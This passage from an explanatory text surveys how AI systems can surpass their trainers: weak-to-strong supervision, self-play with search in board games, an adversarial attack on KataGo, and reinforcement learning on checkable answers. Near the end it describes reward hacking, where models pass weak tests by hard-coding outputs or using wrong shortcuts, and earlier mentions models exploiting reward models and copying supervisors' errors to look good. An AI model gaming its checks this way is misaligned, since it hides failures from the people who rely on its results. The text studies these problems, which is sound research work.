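The table on multiple-choice questions also supports a common objection to this research, that the student may only be showing what it learned in pretraining. The larger OLMo student scored 30.7 points higher than the weak teacher before the teacher had trained it at all. By the formula Burns and colleagues used, this student had already recovered 81% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Training on randomly chosen labels raised this only to 83%.

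Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured recovery from the untrained student's score instead. By this measure, training on the random labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement, and training on the filtered labels recovered 96%. A high PGR can mean that the supervisor taught the student well, or only that its labels did little harm.

The OpenAI results have a similar weakness. On many language tests, giving the largest models five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on correct labels. In chess, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Pretraining had included many chess games, and the weak labels seem to have made the models worse at using what they had learned.

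Burns and colleagues accept much of this, because their aim was to draw out existing knowledge. They hoped that a person who cannot check a million lines of code could still get a model to report whether the code is safe, if the model can already determine this. PGR fits this aim because its ceiling is the same model's performance when trained on correct labels. So even a perfect PGR does not show that the student went beyond its own abilities.

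They were more concerned that their results might be too optimistic. The language models had probably seen questions like the test questions in pretraining, perhaps with answers, whereas no one may have written down what a superhuman model knows. To check, they used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet identified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The stronger DINO model reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones, so it recovered about 42% of the gap. The DINO models could not have seen the answers in pretraining, although they had learned what different objects look like.

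The students in the random feature networks start from zero, so they have no earlier knowledge for training to bring out. They beat their teachers by dropping some of the teachers' errors, which makes the gain real learning. But the teacher's output is their only evidence about the truth, so they can learn only patterns that the teacher has at least partly learned.

Weak supervision can produce a student that exceeds its supervisor, but the student's additional ability has to come from somewhere else, usually pretraining. Weak supervision is still useful for people who want to direct a model that already exceeds them. It does not explain how a model would acquire an ability that neither its pretraining nor its supervisor provided.

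It is also unclear how well supervision on easy problems carries over to hard ones. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as untrained models, or slightly worse. On the language tests, however, large models trained only on easy questions often did well.

### Whether human errors are easier to copy

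Small models may also be a poor substitute for human supervisors. The GPT-4 models had not learned in pretraining to predict what smaller models would write, and the larger ones were worse at copying their supervisors' errors. But language models learn to predict what people write, so a strong model may easily represent a person's mistakes, and according to the theory, a student copies mistakes it can easily represent.

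The OpenAI team tested an extreme version of this problem. Every question included an added sentence with the supervisor's answer, so the student could easily copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 80% to about 5%, although a few tasks still showed a clear gain.

The real risk is probably smaller, because nobody can predict a person's answers perfectly. But a strong student could quickly learn its human supervisors' predictable errors, such as a preference for longer answers, and it would appear to be doing well when measured by how often it agrees with them.

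Burns and colleagues suggested a more direct test, in which eight- or nine-year-olds would supervise the strongest available models. Researchers would know the correct answers, as they do when small models supervise, but the mistakes in the labels would be made by humans.

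## Self-play and search in games

Through self-play, or learning from games against themselves, board game programs have acquired abilities that neither pretraining nor a supervisor gave them. The strongest of these programs also search, trying out possible moves and replies before choosing a move. A program plays better with search than without it, so training it on the results of its searches can improve the moves it picks before searching.

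### How search becomes a teacher

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the company DeepMind described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo Zero has one neural network. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each possible move, and a value v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). Its weights start out random, so its first games are nonsense. Training then repeats a loop:

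1. The network proposes moves for the current position.
2. The search simulates 1,600 continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that it has seldom tried, or that have turned out well so far. At the end of each continuation, the network estimates who is ahead, and the search averages these estimates for each move.
3. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These shares are the search probabilities, π, and the program uses them to choose its move.
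4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result z is 1 for positions where the player to move went on to win, and −1 for the others.
5. Training brings p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the next search.

The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the player to move wins 70% of the games from a given kind of position, the value that minimises this term is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The second term is a sum over all possible moves a, and is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. This is distillation, with the search as the teacher. In the last term, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's weights and c is a small constant (0.0001). This term keeps the weights small, so the network is less likely to memorise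 the quirks of particular games.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 10%, 70% and 20%. Move A looks odd, but the search finds that it captures a large group of stones a few turns later. The search tries A in 960 of its 1,600 simulations, so the search probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Training changes each move's score in proportion to π − p, the search probability minus the network's, which is +0.5 for A, −0.4 for B and −0.1 for C. A single update changes the network slightly. But the network uses the same weights for every position, so it also starts to rate similar moves in other positions more highly.

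Once the network gives A a probability near 60%, the search explores A from the start and can use its simulations to examine the moves that follow. If it finds a strong reply to A, the next round of training lowers A's probability again.

The search plays better than the network alone because it applies the exact rules to each line of play, while the network has to evaluate the position without looking ahead. The advantage is large even after training. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. However, the search relies on the network's estimates wherever it stops before the end of a game, so it can repeat the network's mistakes. The results of finished games provide a check that doesn't depend on those estimates.

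### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The expert is the slow search, and the apprentice is the fast network that learns to imitate it. In ordinary imitation learning the expert stays the same, but here each new apprentice guides the search, which makes the expert stronger. In each round, the apprentice can improve only by as much as the search outplays it.

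They tested the steps separately on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. First, they trained a network to imitate an unguided search. The network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games. Then they used the network to guide the search, and the guided search beat the original in 97% of games. Guidance roughly halved the search's speed, but this mattered little by comparison, since doubling the original search's number of simulations let it beat the undoubled version in only 56% of games.

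Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably outperformed the experts from earlier in training. The apprentices also learned more from the search's full set of probabilities than from its chosen move alone. A network trained on the probabilities predicted the search's moves about as well as one trained on the chosen moves, but it was about 50 Elo points stronger. When two moves are almost equally good, the probabilities show that confusing them matters little.

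The finished program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a hand-designed program, when both ran the same number of simulations. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. The team could not test against the newest version, which was considerably stronger than MoHex 1.0.

### Checkers and backgammon

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the subject of his dispute with Wiener, already learned from its own search. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959), the program scored each position with a weighted sum of 16 factors, drawn from a list of 38, plus a fixed term for the number of pieces. It compared this score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead. If looking ahead gave a better score, it increased the weight of factors that had favoured the position.

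This seems circular, because the program used its scoring formula to judge that formula itself. Samuel recognised this, but argued that a crude formula becomes more trustworthy the further ahead the program applies it, because a good position may by then have led to captured pieces, which are easy to count.

For self-play, Samuel split the program into two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to help it get unstuck. After 28 games, the program played like a "better-than-average player", but its learning was erratic, and at least 20 different factors had had the largest weight at some point. Samuel then made the changes less abrupt, and in the first 28 games of a new series Alpha won 18, drew six and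 lost four.

Samuel reported that a program needed only 8 to 10 hours of play to surpass its author at checkers. In 1967, he wrote in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program had improved greatly but still could not outplay checkers masters.

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, came much closer. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) trained a neural network to predict who would win and used it to choose moves for both sides. After each move, training adjusted the previous prediction towards the new one. At the end of the game, it adjusted the last prediction towards the actual result.

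Tesauro had trained an earlier network, Neurogammon, on records of expert games. A network that saw only the positions of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon after 200,000 games against itself. When he added the hand-designed features that Neurogammon used, such as the strength of a blockade, the self-play network became much better. So human knowledge still helped, even though the network no longer needed to imitate human moves.

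In 1991 TD-Gammon lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players. A later version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had opened certain rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by moving one checker to a risky but promising spot. TD-Gammon rated a different move higher, and when it played out both choices thousands of times with different dice, the results supported that rating. After a few top players won with the new move, nearly everyone adopted it. If experts had voted on the best move beforehand, they would have chosen the old one, because they shared the mistake.

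### AlphaGo, with and without human games

Go was much harder for computers because nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. The first AlphaGo learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that in October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board, which people had thought was at least a decade away. Later versions also started from human games, until AlphaGo Zero started from random play. The table gives their ratings from a tournament with five seconds per move.

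| Program | Started from | Elo rating | Notable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Random play | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

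An earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, with a smaller network, overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. This result is a poor test of whether human games had limited AlphaGo Lee, because the new program also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues compared networks trained on identical data, each of the two main design changes raised the program's rating by about 600 Elo points.

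DeepMind also ran a fairer test, in which it trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games and paired it with a search. The human-trained network played better than AlphaGo Zero at first, and it remained better at predicting professionals' moves. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. Imitating experts had limited the human-trained network, because the best move is sometimes one that experts would not play.

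Imitation limits a system that relies on it throughout training, but a system can start with imitation and still surpass humans. AlphaGo Master first learned from human games, then trained with the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, and ended up far above human level. It lost to AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features and an older way of evaluating positions, so the match can't show whether the human games held it back.

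AlphaGo Lee had also gone beyond its human examples. During the match with Lee Sedol, experts thought its 37th move in one game was a mistake and later realised that it was brilliant. In the interview with Sana, Geoffrey Hinton said that AlphaGo could find such a move because it used search to work out what the right move should have been. This gave it much more training data than the human games alone.

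DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate network for each. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules but no human games (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). The table compares it with a leading program in each game. The time to overtake is based on quick games played during training, and the match results come from 100 games at one minute per move.

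| Game | Time to overtake | Match result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

The training times are short only because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. One chip would have needed more than two years to generate as many chess games as all 5,000 did in four hours. The programs also ran on different hardware during the matches, so the results reflect differences in hardware as well as method. But AlphaZero searched far more selectively, examining 80,000 chess positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

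When AlphaZero appeared, chess programs had been better than people for about two decades. Its advance, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), was to show that a single program design could be both general and strong. AlphaZero also rediscovered the 12 most common human chess openings, so human players had evidently got a good deal right.

### What people still supplied

"Without human knowledge" means without human knowledge of how to play well. The DeepMind team gave AlphaGo Zero the legal moves, the way to score a finished game, and a network suited to a square grid. They also used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the meaning of a Go position, although AlphaZero later managed without this. They designed the search too, and tuned it partly with automatic tests.

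Here people set the test but did not demonstrate or judge moves. The test still determined what the program learned. Samuel noted that if he reversed the sign of the piece term in his formula, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would get better only at that.

Board games also have several features that make self-play work unusually well:

- **Exact rules.** The search knows exactly which position each move leads to. Someone planning a business or a medical treatment usually has to guess.
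- **Cheap practice.** A person who played one game a day would need over 13,000 years to play 4.9 million. Tesauro pointed out that a program learning to trade shares might have only a fixed amount of past data.
- **A certain winner.** The rules decide who won, without a judge.
- **An opponent that keeps pace.** Between equal players, the result of a game without draws carries one bit of information. If one side wins 99% of the time, it carries only about 0.08 bits on average. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, so the games stay informative.

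To make sure the opponent improved, the AlphaGo Zero team tested each new network in 400 games against the current best one. The new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero dropped this test and used the latest network.

### Going in circles

A program can keep beating its previous version without getting any better. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that has learned to play rock can learn to beat itself by switching to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. The same can happen in any game where strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

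Self-play can also get stuck in a small part of a game. Two copies of a program may share a bad strategy that seems to work because neither copy plays the moves that would expose it. Tesauro thought the dice helped TD-Gammon avoid this by forcing it into varied positions. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, and in training it chose the first 30 moves of each game partly at random.

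These measures seemed to work, since AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly without the cycles that earlier researchers had feared. Some also argued that cycles become rarer as players get stronger. But a rating reflects only how a program does against the opponents it has played.

### How amateurs can beat superhuman programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They trained an adversary, a program meant solely to beat KataGo, with about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training had used. During training, the adversary could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

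The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to play far better than any person. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often dropped only one move before the capture. The results form a cycle at superhuman level, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and even amateurs can beat the adversary.

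People could also use the trick. One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start that would normally make a professional with those extra stones almost certain to win.

More search helped only somewhat. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. If the network misjudges nearly every position with such a ring, averaging its estimates does not help until the search reaches the capture. Self-play had not corrected the error, presumably because KataGo seldom attacked its own rings in this way.

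KataGo therefore plays better than the best humans over a whole game against ordinary opponents, but not in every position. It falls short of Cunningham's super-strong grade because many people would have seen the danger to the ring. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might help.

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against a version of KataGo that had practised on these positions and searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the problem persisted after the developers had added newer attacks to the training. In its tests, another retrained adversary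 won 56% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. This adversary used a larger ring, which human players would still find easy to deal with.

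## Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

In mathematics and programming, as in board games, a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. Developers can therefore use such a program to reward a language model during training, so no expert has to demonstrate or grade the work. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The simplest checker compares the model's final answer with a known one. Test suites check code, and proof assistants such as Lean accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. None of these checkers could solve the problems itself.

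### Keeping the attempts that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early version for language models. They started with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and thousands of questions that came with answers but no worked solutions. Then they repeated a loop:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes out its reasoning and an answer for each question.
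2. A program discards every attempt with a wrong answer.
3. For each question it missed, the model sees the correct answer and tries to write reasoning that leads there.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer, and the result starts the next round.

Without the hint in step 3, progress would stop once the model ran out of new questions it could solve.

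On everyday multiple-choice questions, the trained model scored 72.5%, nearly matching the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger that had learned to answer directly. People score 89% on these questions, so the model had not surpassed its human trainers. GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right when it was given only worked examples. After 16 rounds of training, it got 89.5% right on sums of up to five digits.

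### Scoring attempts against one another

STaR throws failures away. Most later systems learn from them too, including DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Its training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and attempt i earns a reward rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

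Training makes the tokens in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The method also limits how much one update can change the model and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose the model makes 8 attempts and 2 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

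| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success or a rare failure has a large effect on the model. When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

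This means a model needs many attempts to learn from very hard questions. If it solves a question once in 100 attempts, a group of 16 attempts will contain a success about 15% of the time. If it solves the question once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will.

### What R1-Zero learned from right and wrong

Before building R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. It gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training started directly from a base model and ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. The model earned one reward for a correct answer, or for code that passed its tests, and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right markers. DeepSeek did not use a reward model for these tasks, because it had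 found that models learn to exploit reward models during long training.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores are far above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also grew much longer, and in them it checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often when going back over a step.

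It is fair to compare R1-Zero with the contestants, but they did not train it. Whoever wrote the answer key knew all the answers, so R1-Zero could at best match them when scored against the key. It could still find better methods of reaching those answers, because the reward did not depend on the method.

Because R1-Zero learned without examples, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language, although that reward made the model slightly less accurate.

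### Proofs that nobody has to grade

Training with an answer key is limited to problems someone has already solved. A proof assistant removes this limit because it can check a proof of a statement nobody has proved before.

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, combined a language model with a search like AlphaZero's and wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean. Another model first translated about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements, and it trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. A bad translation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove the garbled statement.

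At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems by hand, and AlphaProof solved three. One was the hardest in the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some problems, while the contestants had nine hours in total. While working on a contest problem, it generated variations of that problem and trained on the ones it proved.

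### Models that write their own problems

Training also requires problems of the right difficulty, which models can supply. In Absolute Zero, a system from 2025, one model proposes small programming tasks, such as predicting a program's output, and then solves them. Running the program shows whether the task is valid and whether the answer is right, so nobody has to write problems or solutions.

The proposing role has its own reward. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the proposer receives 1 − s, or nothing if s is zero. A task the solver gets right a quarter of the time therefore earns the proposer 0.75, while tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. This keeps the problems near the limit of the model's ability, as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

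Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, tested a simpler loop. The model Qwen3-4B wrote short programs in the language Lua and predicted what each would print, four times per program. If any prediction was wrong, the program was added to the training set, labeled with the Lua interpreter's output. This is supervised training on the interpreter's answers, so the model can learn even from programs it never predicts correctly. Versions that instead rewarded the model's own successes barely changed its score.

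After three rounds, the training set held 2,100 programs, and accuracy on 2,340 fresh test programs had risen from 8.3% to 16.7%. The first round added almost nothing. It is unclear whether training in rounds helped, because a model trained once on 2,100 programs proposed by the original model scored 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference could be chance. The original model already got at least 47.3% right when it could reason in writing before answering. So the loop taught the model to answer more of these questions without written reasoning, but didn't take it past what it could already do with written reasoning.

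Schröder found no clear gain on more realistic work. After training on a larger model's verified solutions to tasks in code repositories, a model with 8 billion weights solved an average of 23 of 46 tasks, up from 20, but the difference could be luck. Two rounds of training on its own experience did not help an agent with 27 billion weights, though it already solved nine in ten of the test tasks and had little room to improve. The experiments were small and had some software failures, so they are weak evidence that the approach cannot work on such work.

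### Whether training creates ability

R1-Zero became much more accurate, possibly because it learned to solve problems that its base model couldn't. Alternatively, training may have made it reliably solve problems that the base model could already solve now and then.

Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

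1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of producing the correct answer on each attempt, the answer will appear at least once in 63% of sets of 100 attempts and in 92% of sets of 256. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@256 unchanged, the model has probably become more reliable at problems it could already solve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern, and often a worse one. They compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, the single-attempt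 score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score over 256 attempts fell.

The starting models also gave a high probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote, which suggests that they could already produce it. In distillation, by contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger teacher's reasoning beat its starting model at every number of attempts.

A smaller test supports the same conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

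### How solid the crossover is

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes reach the right answer by luck. Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) argue that training favours correct reasoning and makes lucky guesses rarer, which pass@k would miss because it measures only whether final answers are correct. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this and read some of the solutions. Of 25 school problems that the starting model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. So did five of six harder competition problems. Luck therefore seems to explain only a small part of the result, although the samples are small.

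A more damaging objection concerns the tests' limit on answer length. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) pointed out that starting models tend to ramble, so the limit cuts off more of their attempts. At a limit of 8,000 tokens, one starting model was cut off 30.6% of the time and its trained version 12.2%. Depending on the limit, the same pair of models could show a crossover or none. Yang rechecked nine public models at the usual limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. Only one showed a statistically significant crossover, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

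Results were mixed with a much higher limit and 1,060 new competition problems. Two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their starting model at some point between 11 and 63 attempts. Two with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Yang also trained a small model with four variants of GRPO. All four resulting models fell behind the starting model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

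Yang attributes the loss at large k to a few problems on which the trained model settled on a single wrong answer and repeated it, so more attempts don't help. These were 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve. Most hard problems got easier with training. Two AIME problems show both outcomes. The starting model solved each of them 14 times in 128 attempts, while the trained model solved one 105 times and the other not once.

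### Solutions the starting model did not find

The best-known evidence on the other side is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for much longer than usual. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL reported that the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks and levelled off on others. Yang found that the ProRL model was also one of two small models that fell behind on competition mathematics. These findings are compatible because the gains and the loss were on different kinds of problem.

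Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game about building factories that sort robots by coloured patterns. They invented a text language for it, so that no solution in that language could have been in the pretraining data. Their starting model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary pass-or-fail training brought no improvement, as expected when every attempt in a group fails and receives the same reward.

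The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a solution passed. After about 100 steps, the model produced full solutions, but only occasionally. The team switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, and for another 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1%. Then it rose sharply, and by the end the model solved all the test puzzles. In separate experiments with simulated bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of what they had practised, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea.

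In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) identified what the new ability consisted of. Their model learned rules for shortening strings of letters, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, while the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve such problems within 16.

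It did so by combining rules. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" and no longer wrote "bc" in between. Early in training it only got better at applying single rules, and it came to rely mainly on combinations later. Unexpectedly, models that had seen several shortening steps in a row during pretraining learned to combine them, while models that had seen about as many shortening steps scattered among other steps did not.

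The same team got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to work through step by step within the length limit, each within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required. But the length limit created much of the difficulty in both experiments, and the starting model might have reached the answers step by step if it had more room. The experiments therefore show only that training added a compact way of doing something the model could already do in small steps.

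### How reliability can turn into ability

That result suggests the two explanations are less opposed than they look. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each right half the time. It will complete the whole solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution 35% of the time, and at 99% it will do so 90% of the time. The solution is new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new reasoning by combining smaller tasks the model can already solve.

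*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses this to predict when training will help. If the model already produces complete solutions sometimes, training makes them common. If it has the component skills but almost never puts them together, training may or may not teach it to combine them. If it lacks the skills, it needs other teaching first. In tests with three small models, some could perform every component reliably but learned nothing from rewards, because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples of combining the skills was enough for them to start learning.

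Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that a little teaching can have a large effect in mathematics too. Across five models, ordinary training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 points. The team then added a stronger model's solutions to just 20 problems at or beyond the limit of what each model could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. The share rose to 9.8 points above that of the starting models. Because this gain came with help from a stronger model, it is only weak evidence of what a checker can achieve alone.

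The length of training also matters. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained tiny models on puzzles where a key usually opens a chest, but switching to a hammer is sometimes better after the key has failed twice. Before each run, they calculated the expected number of groups of attempts that would include a successful switch. When they expected about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half of the runs did, and with 80, nine in ten did.

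When the pretraining games seldom showed the switch, no run learned to use it, and training made its use even rarer because the key usually worked. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to use the switch at one of these low frequencies. The number 35 is specific to this puzzle and changes with the training settings, but it is probably true more widely that an ability that seems out of reach may only need more training.

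### What the dispute means for exceeding the trainers

If checkable rewards only make existing abilities reliable, the starting model's abilities limit what this training can achieve. Developers of the best models would then have to improve pretraining to go further, since there is no stronger model for theirs to learn from.

Even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right about that limit, models could still outdo the people who trained them. The starting model may, once in many thousands of attempts, combine what it learned from different people in a way that none of them did. A checker can pick out that attempt, and training can then teach the model to succeed that way routinely. For an open problem in mathematics, one success in a million attempts is enough, provided a proof assistant can verify it.

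If training also builds new procedures, the limit moves. A solution the model found by luck in one round becomes a single step in the next, as happened with the letter strings. Progress can continue as long as there are problems the model can only just solve and a checker that marks its answers correctly.

The experiments with new puzzles show that training can take a model beyond what it could practically find before. On standard mathematics tests with ordinary amounts of training, however, most of the measured gain still looks like greater reliability on problems the model could already sometimes solve. Nearly all of these studies used models with 32 billion weights or fewer. The leading companies train far larger models for longer, so the balance between new abilities and reliability could be different in their models.

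### When the checker is wrong

A model trained against a checker learns to produce whatever the checker accepts. Suppose a task asks for a program that identifies leap years, and the tests cover 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024. A program that accepts every year divisible by four will pass, although it is wrong about 2100. Training will reinforce it just as strongly as a correct program. A model can also pass the tests without solving the problem at all, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

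Weak tests are common. In 2023, researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, to about 80 times as many cases. Models' scores fell considerably because many programs that had passed the original tests were wrong.

In mathematics, the usual weakness is that the program checks only the final answer. STaR's multiple-choice questions had five options, so blind guessing would have been right a fifth of the time, and the filter would have kept whatever reasoning came before the guess. Abdulsalam and colleagues could count such cases because they could test every step themselves, while their checker tested only the format and the last letter. A model trained in STaR's way, by copying its successful attempts in full, learned many invalid shortcuts, while one trained with GRPO on the same problems learned far fewer.

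The difference comes from the failures. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, and some habit appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the habit up or down in proportion to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and four of six failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 1/2 − 4/6. This is negative, so training discourages the shortcut, whereas training the model to copy the successes would have taught it. But reinforcement learning discourages a bad habit only if the habit usually leads to wrong answers. Both methods reinforce an invalid step that reliably produces the right answer.

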